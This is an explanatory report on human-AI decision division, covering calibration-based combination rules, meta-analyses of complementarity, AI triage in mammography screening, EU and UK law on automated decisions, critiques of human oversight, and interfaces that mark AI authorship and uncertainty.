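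Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to overuse and 30% to some other cause, while the doctor thinks there is another cause. In the past, the doctor has said "another cause" for 80% of patients who had one and for 20% of patients who had overuse. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for another cause and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for overuse. The combined probability of another cause is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

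This calculation assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, the doctor's answer is unrelated to the model's. If both relied on the same phrase in the message, the method counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this problem using 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people, who saw the same images as the model. When they adjusted the model's confidence, the best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. It did in a second test, which used pictures of skin lesions and a simulated person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

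A clinic whose doctors know their patients well may therefore benefit more from combination than from delegation. But the doctor has to judge every message before the rule can merge that judgment with the system's, so the clinic loses the time that delegation would save.

### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that letting the more confident party decide can fail even if both parties' confidence is perfectly calibrated.

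Imagine that a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient's elbow pain comes from overuse, in 100 cases.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Cases | Cases that are overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor estimates an 80% chance of overuse in 50 cases, of which 40 are overuse, and a 40% chance in the other 50, of which 20 are overuse. The same is true of the AI. If each answers "overuse" whenever their estimate is above 50%, each gets 70 of the 100 cases right.

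An 80% estimate that the cause is overuse is more confident than a 40% estimate, because 40% implies only 60% confidence in another cause. If the pair follows the more confident party, it therefore answers "overuse" in all 20 disagreements and is wrong each time. It gets only 60 cases right, fewer than either would alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% in each disagreement, which leads to the same mistakes.

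Answering "not overuse" in every disagreement would get 80 cases right here. But in another clinic, all 20 disagreements could be overuse, with 30 overuse cases in the first row and 10 in the last. Both parties would still be calibrated and would still get 70 right alone, but the same rule would get 60 right. No one could tell from the estimates which clinic they were in.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, which is a very low bar. They prove that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same party. The one exception is that it may switch to another party who is completely certain, because a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain. Even 95% confidence is not enough for a guarantee, because a party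 that confident may be right less than 95% of the time when the other party disagrees. The exception suggests giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors. For instance, a doctor could let the software's advice stand unless it recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner.

This worst-case result shows that each of the other rules fails in some setting, but not how common such settings are. Groups often do better than individuals when their errors are independent. In Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, a majority vote is more accurate than any one juror if each juror is independently more likely to be right than wrong. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a language model err independently, so Peng and colleagues favour learning from records of what both parties concluded in the same cases and what turned out to be true. Showing the doctor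 a well-calibrated confidence score therefore does not guarantee better decisions either.

Collecting such records conflicts with the purpose of delegation. Once the software handles most messages alone, the clinic stops learning what the doctor would have said about them. To find out whether the division still made sense, the clinic would have to keep sending a sample of messages to both the software and the doctor, and follow up with the patients.

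### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments to see how often people and AI complement each other. Margondai and colleagues note that most of these experiments predate the most capable language models and often used simple classifiers. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed up with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis.

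Both analyses report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means people working with AI did better than the comparison group, and 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
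| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using the stronger of the two alone. The 2026 figure for the second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest, so the two figures in a column can't simply be subtracted from each other. The confidence intervals for the two years overlap too much to show that complementarity has become rarer.

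In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together outperformed the better of the two when people were better than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues, who analyzed seven clinical case studies, offer one explanation for the losses. They describe a "dominance trap", in which working with an AI that is much better than they are can discourage people from correcting the errors it still makes. People can also reduce accuracy by overruling a strong AI when it is right, as many of Liu's dermatology participants did when they kept their own wrong answers.

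The 2026 analysis gives some support to dividing the work. Results were better when people and AI split the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks, compared with both people alone (*p* = 0.005) and the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). However, splitting a task into parts differs from routing whole cases. The findings are also exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments, which makes a chance finding more likely, and experiments with divided labour may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that were easier to split.

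Results vary widely around these averages. Most of the review was also automated. AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. A second agent, built on models from a different family, largely agreed with the first, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that both could make similar mistakes.

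### AI triage in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which included more than 100,000 women, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each one. In MASAI, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so MASAI combined triage with advice.

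The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the difference as a 12% reduction, but a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.41).

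Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (*p* = 0.031), and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The case counts reported by ecancer make the gain in detection harder to interpret. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 additional cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

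MASAI shows that a screening programme can cut radiologists' reading by almost half without missing many more cancers, at least with the AI system it used and fairly experienced radiologists. It can't show complementarity in the strict sense, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone, and it can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images.

The triage was far from perfect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to past mammograms from Norway. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5%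 of the interval cancers. Better software could not have flagged all of the interval cancers, since ecancer cites estimates that only 20% to 30% of such cancers were detectable on the previous mammogram.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* evaluated a different arrangement, in which the AI replaced the second radiologist and a further human review settled certain cases, including those where the AI and the first radiologist disagreed about recalling a woman. Human readings fell by 46%, but the number of these reviews rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at another. If a review takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, reading time still fell by about 40%.

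In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers made their decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. This resembles the arrangement that Peng and colleagues' theorem permits, except that the AI need not be certain, because it can only prompt another human review. Using the AI this way adds to the radiologists' work.

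A bolder division would let the AI clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 past examinations in Norway. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same share applied to the 262 cancers found by standard reading in MASAI, about seven would have been missed. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether radiologists with 70% fewer images to read would have found enough additional cancers to offset those missed.

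## Decisions kept for people whatever the system's accuracy

A clinic that divided its work by accuracy alone would give the software every case it handles better than the doctor. That could include deciding which patients with elbow pain see a specialist this month and which ones wait. A patient who had to wait might complain that no person had considered the case, and telling the patient that the software is right 90% of the time and the doctor 86.4% would not address that complaint. European and British law gives such complaints some weight, but researchers dispute how much good the required human involvement does.

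### Grounds other than accuracy

One reason to keep a decision with a person is that someone has to answer for the result. A doctor who turns down a referral can explain why, apologise and, in a bad enough case, lose their licence, none of which makes sense for software. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns its behaviour, because neither its makers nor its operators can predict that behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. A clinic could still pay compensation for its software's errors, as manufacturers do for faulty products. Accountability therefore requires a human decision only if the clinic owes the patient more than money, such as an explanation from somebody who could have decided otherwise.

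The patient may also need to contest the decision, which means presenting overlooked facts to someone who can change it. That person need not have made the original decision. The clinic could let the software allocate appointments and promise a doctor's review to anyone who asks, but this would do little for patients who are too ill to appeal or don't know they can.

Some choices depend on the chooser's own values. Two patients with the same injury and the same odds may reasonably choose differently between an operation and months of physiotherapy, perhaps because one of them plays the violin for a living. Software can estimate the odds, but the patient should decide, because the right choice depends on what the patient cares about. A doctor who decides on the patient's behalf violates this principle as much as software would.

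The case is harder when the patient is unconscious and relatives have to choose. In their 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68% of the time. Software that predicted these preferences more accurately might serve the patient's values better than the family does.

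Finally, some tasks are worth doing oneself. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, call this the "experiential value of human involvement". They cite earlier research in which people felt less ownership of text that AI had ghostwritten for them, and young professionals felt less accomplishment when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work. That value is a good reason to write one's own poem or plan one's own holiday, but a doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis is a poor reason to expose patients to more mistakes.

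### What a weaker human decision costs

If the clinic from the previous section required the doctor to decide every case alone, 36 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer than if the software decided every case, and these are the patients the requirement was meant to protect. Having the doctor review the software's answers would not reliably prevent these extra errors, because when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone.

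In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases, in which judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. If those estimates are even roughly right, many defendants sat in jail because a judge made the decision instead of the algorithm.

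A human decision doesn't guarantee the other benefits either. A judge may give no reasons, or give reasons that had little to do with the decision, and two judges may treat the same defendant differently. An auditor can run an algorithm on thousands of invented cases to see how it treats each group, which nobody can do with a judge.

Defenders of human decisions can answer some of these objections. The bail simulations scored decisions on a few measurable outcomes, while a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children. Average accuracy also may not show who is affected by the errors. A patient whose record contains a mistake may get the same wrong answer from every clinic that uses the software, whereas different doctors would probably err on different patients. Human review gives that patient a way to get the answer corrected.

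There are also options between having a person decide every case and having a person decide none. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients ask a doctor to decide their case again. If their cases resemble everyone else's, the clinic loses about two right answers instead of 36. It may even gain some, because patients who appeal are more likely to have received a wrong answer and can supply facts that the software lacked. Accuracy is therefore a strong objection to requiring an official to make every first decision, but a much weaker objection to a right to human review. It hardly applies to the violinist's choice, because the patient's own judgment determines which answer is right.

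### What people want to keep for themselves

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out actions for a user. Each person rated one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

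The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for medicine and physical health (1.95), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 31.8% of the answers were "none". Across all tasks, people chose "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time. Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor was associated with the wish to automate, holding the others constant.

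| Factor | Associated change in the wish to automate |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy, per point | No clear association |
| Importance for one's own well-being or identity, per point | No clear association |
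| Importance for the well-being of loved ones, per point | No clear association |

Respondents were told to assume that the AI could do the task, yet trust still mattered most. The value they placed on doing things themselves also mattered, but its association was only about a sixth as large. The association with wanting the AI to lead explains little, because that is very close to wanting it to do more. The survey also provides almost no evidence about answerability or contesting a decision, because people rated tasks an AI would do for them, not decisions an organisation would make about them.

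Many participants said in their own words that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say, which Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". There is little evidence that this preference is common. Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. The AI was asked to carry out the task in 48.0% of answers and to help or collaborate in 66.2%, with 25.6% asking for both.

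Some people may have taken their final say for granted, since nobody asked about it directly. The researchers also asked the open question only of people who wanted at least some AI involvement, which left out those keenest to decide for themselves. Wheeler and colleagues cite a separate audit of 844 work tasks, in which Shao and colleagues found that workers wanted more human control over nearly half of the tasks than experts thought technically necessary.

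### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rules apply however accurate the system is.

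An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the computer's output. *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2023, limits a related way to avoid it. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

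The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases, so the score already affected people significantly. If the score didn't count as a decision, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe no explanation for the refusal, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

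Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. How often people follow a score therefore matters, but it is a poor measure of their judgment. Two loan officers might each follow the score in 98 of 100 cases. One reads every file and departs from the score in the two cases where it is wrong, while the other departs from it in two cases at random. Only the first can tell when the score is wrong, and the rate doesn't show this difference. The Court's test makes more sense as a way to find out who holds the reasons for a refusal than as a test of whether the loan officer was thinking.

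In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. If the clinic's staff almost always booked appointments according to the software's urgency score, a court could plausibly treat the score as the decision. Because the score uses health data, the contract exception would not be enough, and the clinic would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

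This text of Article 22 still applied in December 2026, but the European Commission had proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the proposal could make automated decisions the default in areas such as employment and credit and reduce human intervention to a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February.

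### Meaningful involvement and effective oversight

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling and allows a minister to specify cases that do or don't qualify. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions, apparently including this one, came into force on 5 February 2026, according to RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*.

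Failing the test now matters less in the UK than in the EU. The law firm Freshfields says the Act largely lifts the old ban on significant automated decisions but keeps it for those that use specially protected data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, British law now requires a person in lending at the appeal instead of the first decision. The clinic would still be covered by the ban because it uses health data.

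Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

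None of these duties applied in December 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

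Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. Training in evaluating AI output did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from altered advice. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) complain in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* that the Act offers limited guidance on building effective oversight into a system. A company could satisfy much of Article 14's wording with a warning, a manual and an override button, and still have overseers who catch few errors.

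### Asking people for oversight they can't provide

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies, which restrict solely automated decisions, preserve officials' discretion to override an algorithm, or require meaningful human input. All of these approaches depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues from the research that people mostly can't. The rules can then make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

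Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then have to submit that justification for public review and approval. If the oversight were only nominal, this process would reveal it before the system harmed anyone. But algorithms would also have to meet a higher standard than governments usually set for the human decisions they replace. If the bail estimates are right, a long approval process would keep some people in jail who could safely have gone home.

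A different reply is that people can be useful without correcting errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list nine roles for a person, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to say which role they mean, since each needs different skills and powers. This limits what Green's evidence shows, because an official who misses errors might still listen to an applicant with respect. But the argument supports fewer of these roles than it seems to, because an official who can't tell why the software refused a loan can't honestly give the reasons for the refusal.

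Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), treat people's ability to oversee a system as dependent on the job. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, enough insight into the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. The doctor with forty unanswered messages has full power over each draft and presumably means well, but has little time to examine the elbow inference and may be too tired to try. On this account, Green's evidence shows that many oversight jobs are badly designed, but not whether better-designed ones would work.

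*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines what happens to human overseers after a failure. The title refers to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over the technology. Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators failed to notice that a valve was stuck open, partly because a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators. A doctor who signs a hurriedly checked draft could likewise be held responsible for an inference that the software presented as fact.

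Operators are sometimes at fault, though. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the journey, so blaming the driver was reasonable, even though the case looks like a moral crumple zone. The investigators also faulted Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about drivers' complacency, which makes the decision not to charge the company much harder to defend.

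Responsibility can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from relying on the aid than those who did not. Removing all responsibility from operators could therefore make their oversight worse. However, the participants could check the aid against their instruments, so the result is weak evidence about operators who have nothing to check against.

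Jerry and colleagues try to make the reviewer's job more manageable. In their design for AI-written medication instructions, automated checks compare each text with the patient's medication data. A text goes to mandatory human review if the dose or timing conflicts, a safety warning is missing or the text is too hard to read. The reviewer sees which passage caused the alert and can edit or reject it, and the system logs the reasons. A supervisor monitors how often alerts and overrides occur and adjusts the thresholds. Jerry and colleagues have built the design but have not reported a test with users. The checks would probably catch ibuprofen recommended to a patient on a blood thinner, but a mistaken diagnosis of overuse could pass them all and reach the patient without human review if it was clearly written and consistent with the record.

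## Showing who produced and who decided what

The doctor's reply about the elbow arrives under the doctor's name, and the patient can't see that software wrote most of it. An "AI-generated" banner would show that, but not which statements are guesses, whether anyone checked the ibuprofen against the patient's other medicines, or who decided that the arm didn't need an examination.

### Four marks on one draft

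An interface can mark four things about a statement: who wrote it, what it is based on, whether anyone has checked it, and who made the decision it contains. The usual AI label marks only the first. Since software wrote the whole elbow draft, the label applies to all three statements and can't help the doctor choose which ones to check.

| Statement | Who wrote it | What it rests on | Who has checked it | Who decides |
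|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blood test was normal | AI | Monday's laboratory report | Nobody yet | Nothing to decide |
| The pain most likely comes from overuse | AI | Inference from the patient's message | Nobody yet | Doctor (still open) |
| Take ibuprofen for a week, and book an x-ray if the pain persists | AI | The overuse inference, without the medication list | Nobody yet | Doctor (still open) |

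A screen built on this table could still look much like an ordinary message. The blood result would link to the laboratory report. The overuse sentence would appear in a different style, with a note that the software inferred it from the message. The ibuprofen advice would have a note that it depends on the overuse and that the software hasn't checked the medication list. Both sentences would stay marked open until the doctor adopted, changed or deleted them. If the doctor phoned and learned that the patient had spent the weekend painting a ceiling, the note beside the overuse sentence would change to "patient's account by phone", with the doctor's name, even if the AI's wording stayed the same.

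These marks are reliable only if the data behind them is. A language model can give a false answer when asked which sources it used for a sentence, so the software should log which parts of the medical record it retrieved. But the log can't show whether the retrieved text supports the sentence, or whether the doctor read the sentence before clicking.

### Labels, yes-or-no and graded

Readers often take an AI label as a sign that the content is less accurate. In experiments that Altay and Gilardi published in 2024, people rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

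In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a "Made with AI" banner with a sidebar that listed sources and counted how many of a summary's claims had support. They had 81 people each rate three short summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person saw one summary with the banner, one with the sidebar and one with neither. Some of the summaries were true, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty".

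| | Average rating, false summaries | Average rating, true summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The banner was the same on true and false summaries, so it contained nothing that could help people tell them apart. The choice of topics could also explain the difference. Without a label, the false summaries were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. With the banner, the topics were swapped. If people found quantum computing harder to believe, that alone would produce roughly the pattern in the first two rows.

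Topic alone is unlikely to explain the sidebar's much larger effect. But the researchers set the sidebar by hand to show full support for every true summary and none for any false one, so a participant could have scored perfectly by reading only the sidebar. The experiment therefore shows that people follow an evidence display, but not what they do when the display is wrong.

A working version would often be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also built a program that scores a text by splitting it into claims and searching the web for each one. It lowers the score if the model contradicts itself when answering the same question five times. They ran it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which a second model had judged to contain fabrications. A randomly chosen sound answer scored higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The web evidence alone did slightly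 worse than chance, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. In the clinic, this kind of display would work best for the blood test, which has one authoritative source, and worst for the overuse, which has none.

The label can also show a degree instead of a yes or no. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, built PILOT, a prototype for the social network Bluesky. Ten people tried three versions. Two put a simple label on accounts whose posts looked machine-written, and the third showed a number instead. Five people preferred the number, and one was glad that the label had gone "from a straight red AI to a 41 AI".

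That 41 is easy to misread. It is a detector's estimate of how machine-written an account's recent posts look, not the probability that AI wrote the post on the screen or the share of it that AI wrote. A post written by a person would get a high number if the account usually published AI text. Choi and Chandrasekharan acknowledge that grading the label made it seem less certain to some people without ensuring that they understood it. The numbered version also had many extra controls, which may have affected people's opinion of it.

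The label still influenced what people did. One participant demoted the posts that carried it, and another wanted a way to contest mistakes. Anyone contesting a label needs to know where it came from, so the feed design in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) separates AI use the creator declared from AI use a detector flagged.

### Timelines and edit histories

A timeline shows who did what at each stage of the work. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, collected 69 design ideas for news articles from ten designers and built four of them:

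- a short text
- a role timeline, on which icons of a journalist and a robot take turns
- a task timeline of the five stages of producing an article, with details that appear when the reader points at a stage
- a chatbot that answers set questions about how the article came about

They then showed 32 people two BBC articles, each in two versions. In the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote the headline and lightly adjusted the style. In the mostly AI version, it wrote the whole article from the headline. Each person saw every version with every design.

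Readers could usually tell the two versions apart with every design. The short text was worst at conveying the individual steps, and readers most often ranked it last. One reader thought it looked like "a legal disclaimer". The chatbot gave the most detail, but readers found it the hardest to understand. They spent about 150 seconds on it and its questionnaire, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the other designs.

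The format also changed how readers interpreted the same facts. When an article was mostly human, readers saw more AI involvement with the role timeline than with any other design, with odds about 3.5 to 5 times as high. One reader said it gave the idea that the roles were "half half". When an article was mostly AI, readers saw more human involvement with the task timeline than with the text or the chatbot, although the confidence intervals include no difference. A likely reason for both shifts is that a timeline gives each step similar space, whether it is writing 400 words or choosing a topic.

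The same problem would arise in the clinic. "AI drafted, doctor edited, doctor sent" applies whether the doctor examined the arm and rewrote the diagnosis or only moved a comma. Kusters and colleagues measured readers' impressions of who did the work, not whether readers could spot a false claim. But one of their readers wanted to know, for high-impact stories, "if AI made that assumption or a person", which is closer to the problem in the clinic. To show this, the designer has to mark the assumption itself.

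PILOT similarly records where each rule that shapes a person's feed came from: a reaction to a post, a setting the user typed in, or an AI suggestion the user accepted. In the fullest version, users can also see how the rules changed over time and return to an earlier state. Participants used the visible rules to make corrections as much as to see where the rules came from. One found a rule the system had inferred and deleted it because "that's not really what I meant by trivia". But three of the ten participants noticed a fault, knew how to fix it and left it alone, so users won't always make corrections even when they can see the history and change the rules.

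### Adopting a recommendation

An edit history shows who changed the words, but it may not show who decided. PILOT treats the decision as a separate step. A user can describe the feed they want in plain language, and a language model turns the description into suggested rules, but no rule takes effect until the user accepts it.

The clinic could do the same by adding separate "adopt" buttons for the overuse and the ibuprofen, apart from the button that sends the message. The record would then distinguish a doctor who chose ibuprofen from one who only sent a message that mentioned it. Forty messages with two such decisions each would require 80 more clicks, and busy doctors would probably start clicking without reading. Their clicks would then be weak evidence of a decision, just as the lenders' formal power to decide did not settle the SCHUFA case. PILOT offers little evidence on how carefully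 people accept suggestions, because only four of the ten participants made a plain-language request in its fullest version.

### Marking what is left to judge

An interface can point to the parts of a text that still need the reader's judgment, instead of describing how the text came about. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI answers and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Some highlighted a single date and others a whole paragraph. One reader highlighted the relation between two sentences, because the first described something as observed in 1054 and the second described it as first detected in 1968. Readers did not want to see every uncertainty at once, and several asked for the parts most worth checking to come first.

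Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, a system that highlights such passages in the text and lists them by priority. For most passages, the priority is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the facts support the passage. Possible contradictions between or within sentences get a separate score. Clicking a passage opens a card that explains what is doubtful about it, suggests what to do, and estimates how much effort that would take. The suggestions include searching the web, asking the same model to clarify, comparing several models, leaving the matter open, and dropping the passage.

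In the main experiment, 18 people had to prepare an AI answer for a teammate but could check only a limited number of statements. They used U-Lens for some answers and, for others, a simpler display that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload. Both displays estimated support the same way, so U-Lens's advantage probably came from the finer highlighting, ranking, explanations and suggested actions it added. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

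For the elbow draft, a display like this would be more useful than a banner if it listed overuse first. But none of the suggested actions would settle whether overuse was the cause, so a clinical version would need its own, such as "ask about recent activity" or "check for blood thinners". The participants were also aged 18 to 26 and working on biographies, historical events and scientific concepts, where a web search can settle many doubts.

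### When person and AI write together

Marking who wrote a sentence is simple unless a person and an AI have both worked on it. Suppose a doctor keeps the AI's first clause, rewrites the second, and asks the AI to make the result friendlier. An edit history would record every step, but if someone copied the final text elsewhere, the copy would not include that history.

Researchers can try to estimate an AI's influence on a text by measuring how similar the text is to the AI's output. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people complete two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story, with an AI suggestion available for at least one task. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task, and a set of key points and a proposed structure for the creative one. They compared each response with the suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment,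 because a writer may change the words but keep the argument or the tone.

They used the same method to score responses from people who had not seen the suggestion. This baseline is essential because two people writing about the same story will independently produce similar sentences. People who saw the complete answer wrote texts more similar to it than the baseline responses were. But the key points and the complete answer were used in different tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the task. All the suggestions were accurate, so the similarity shows that people adopted them but not that they over-relied on them.

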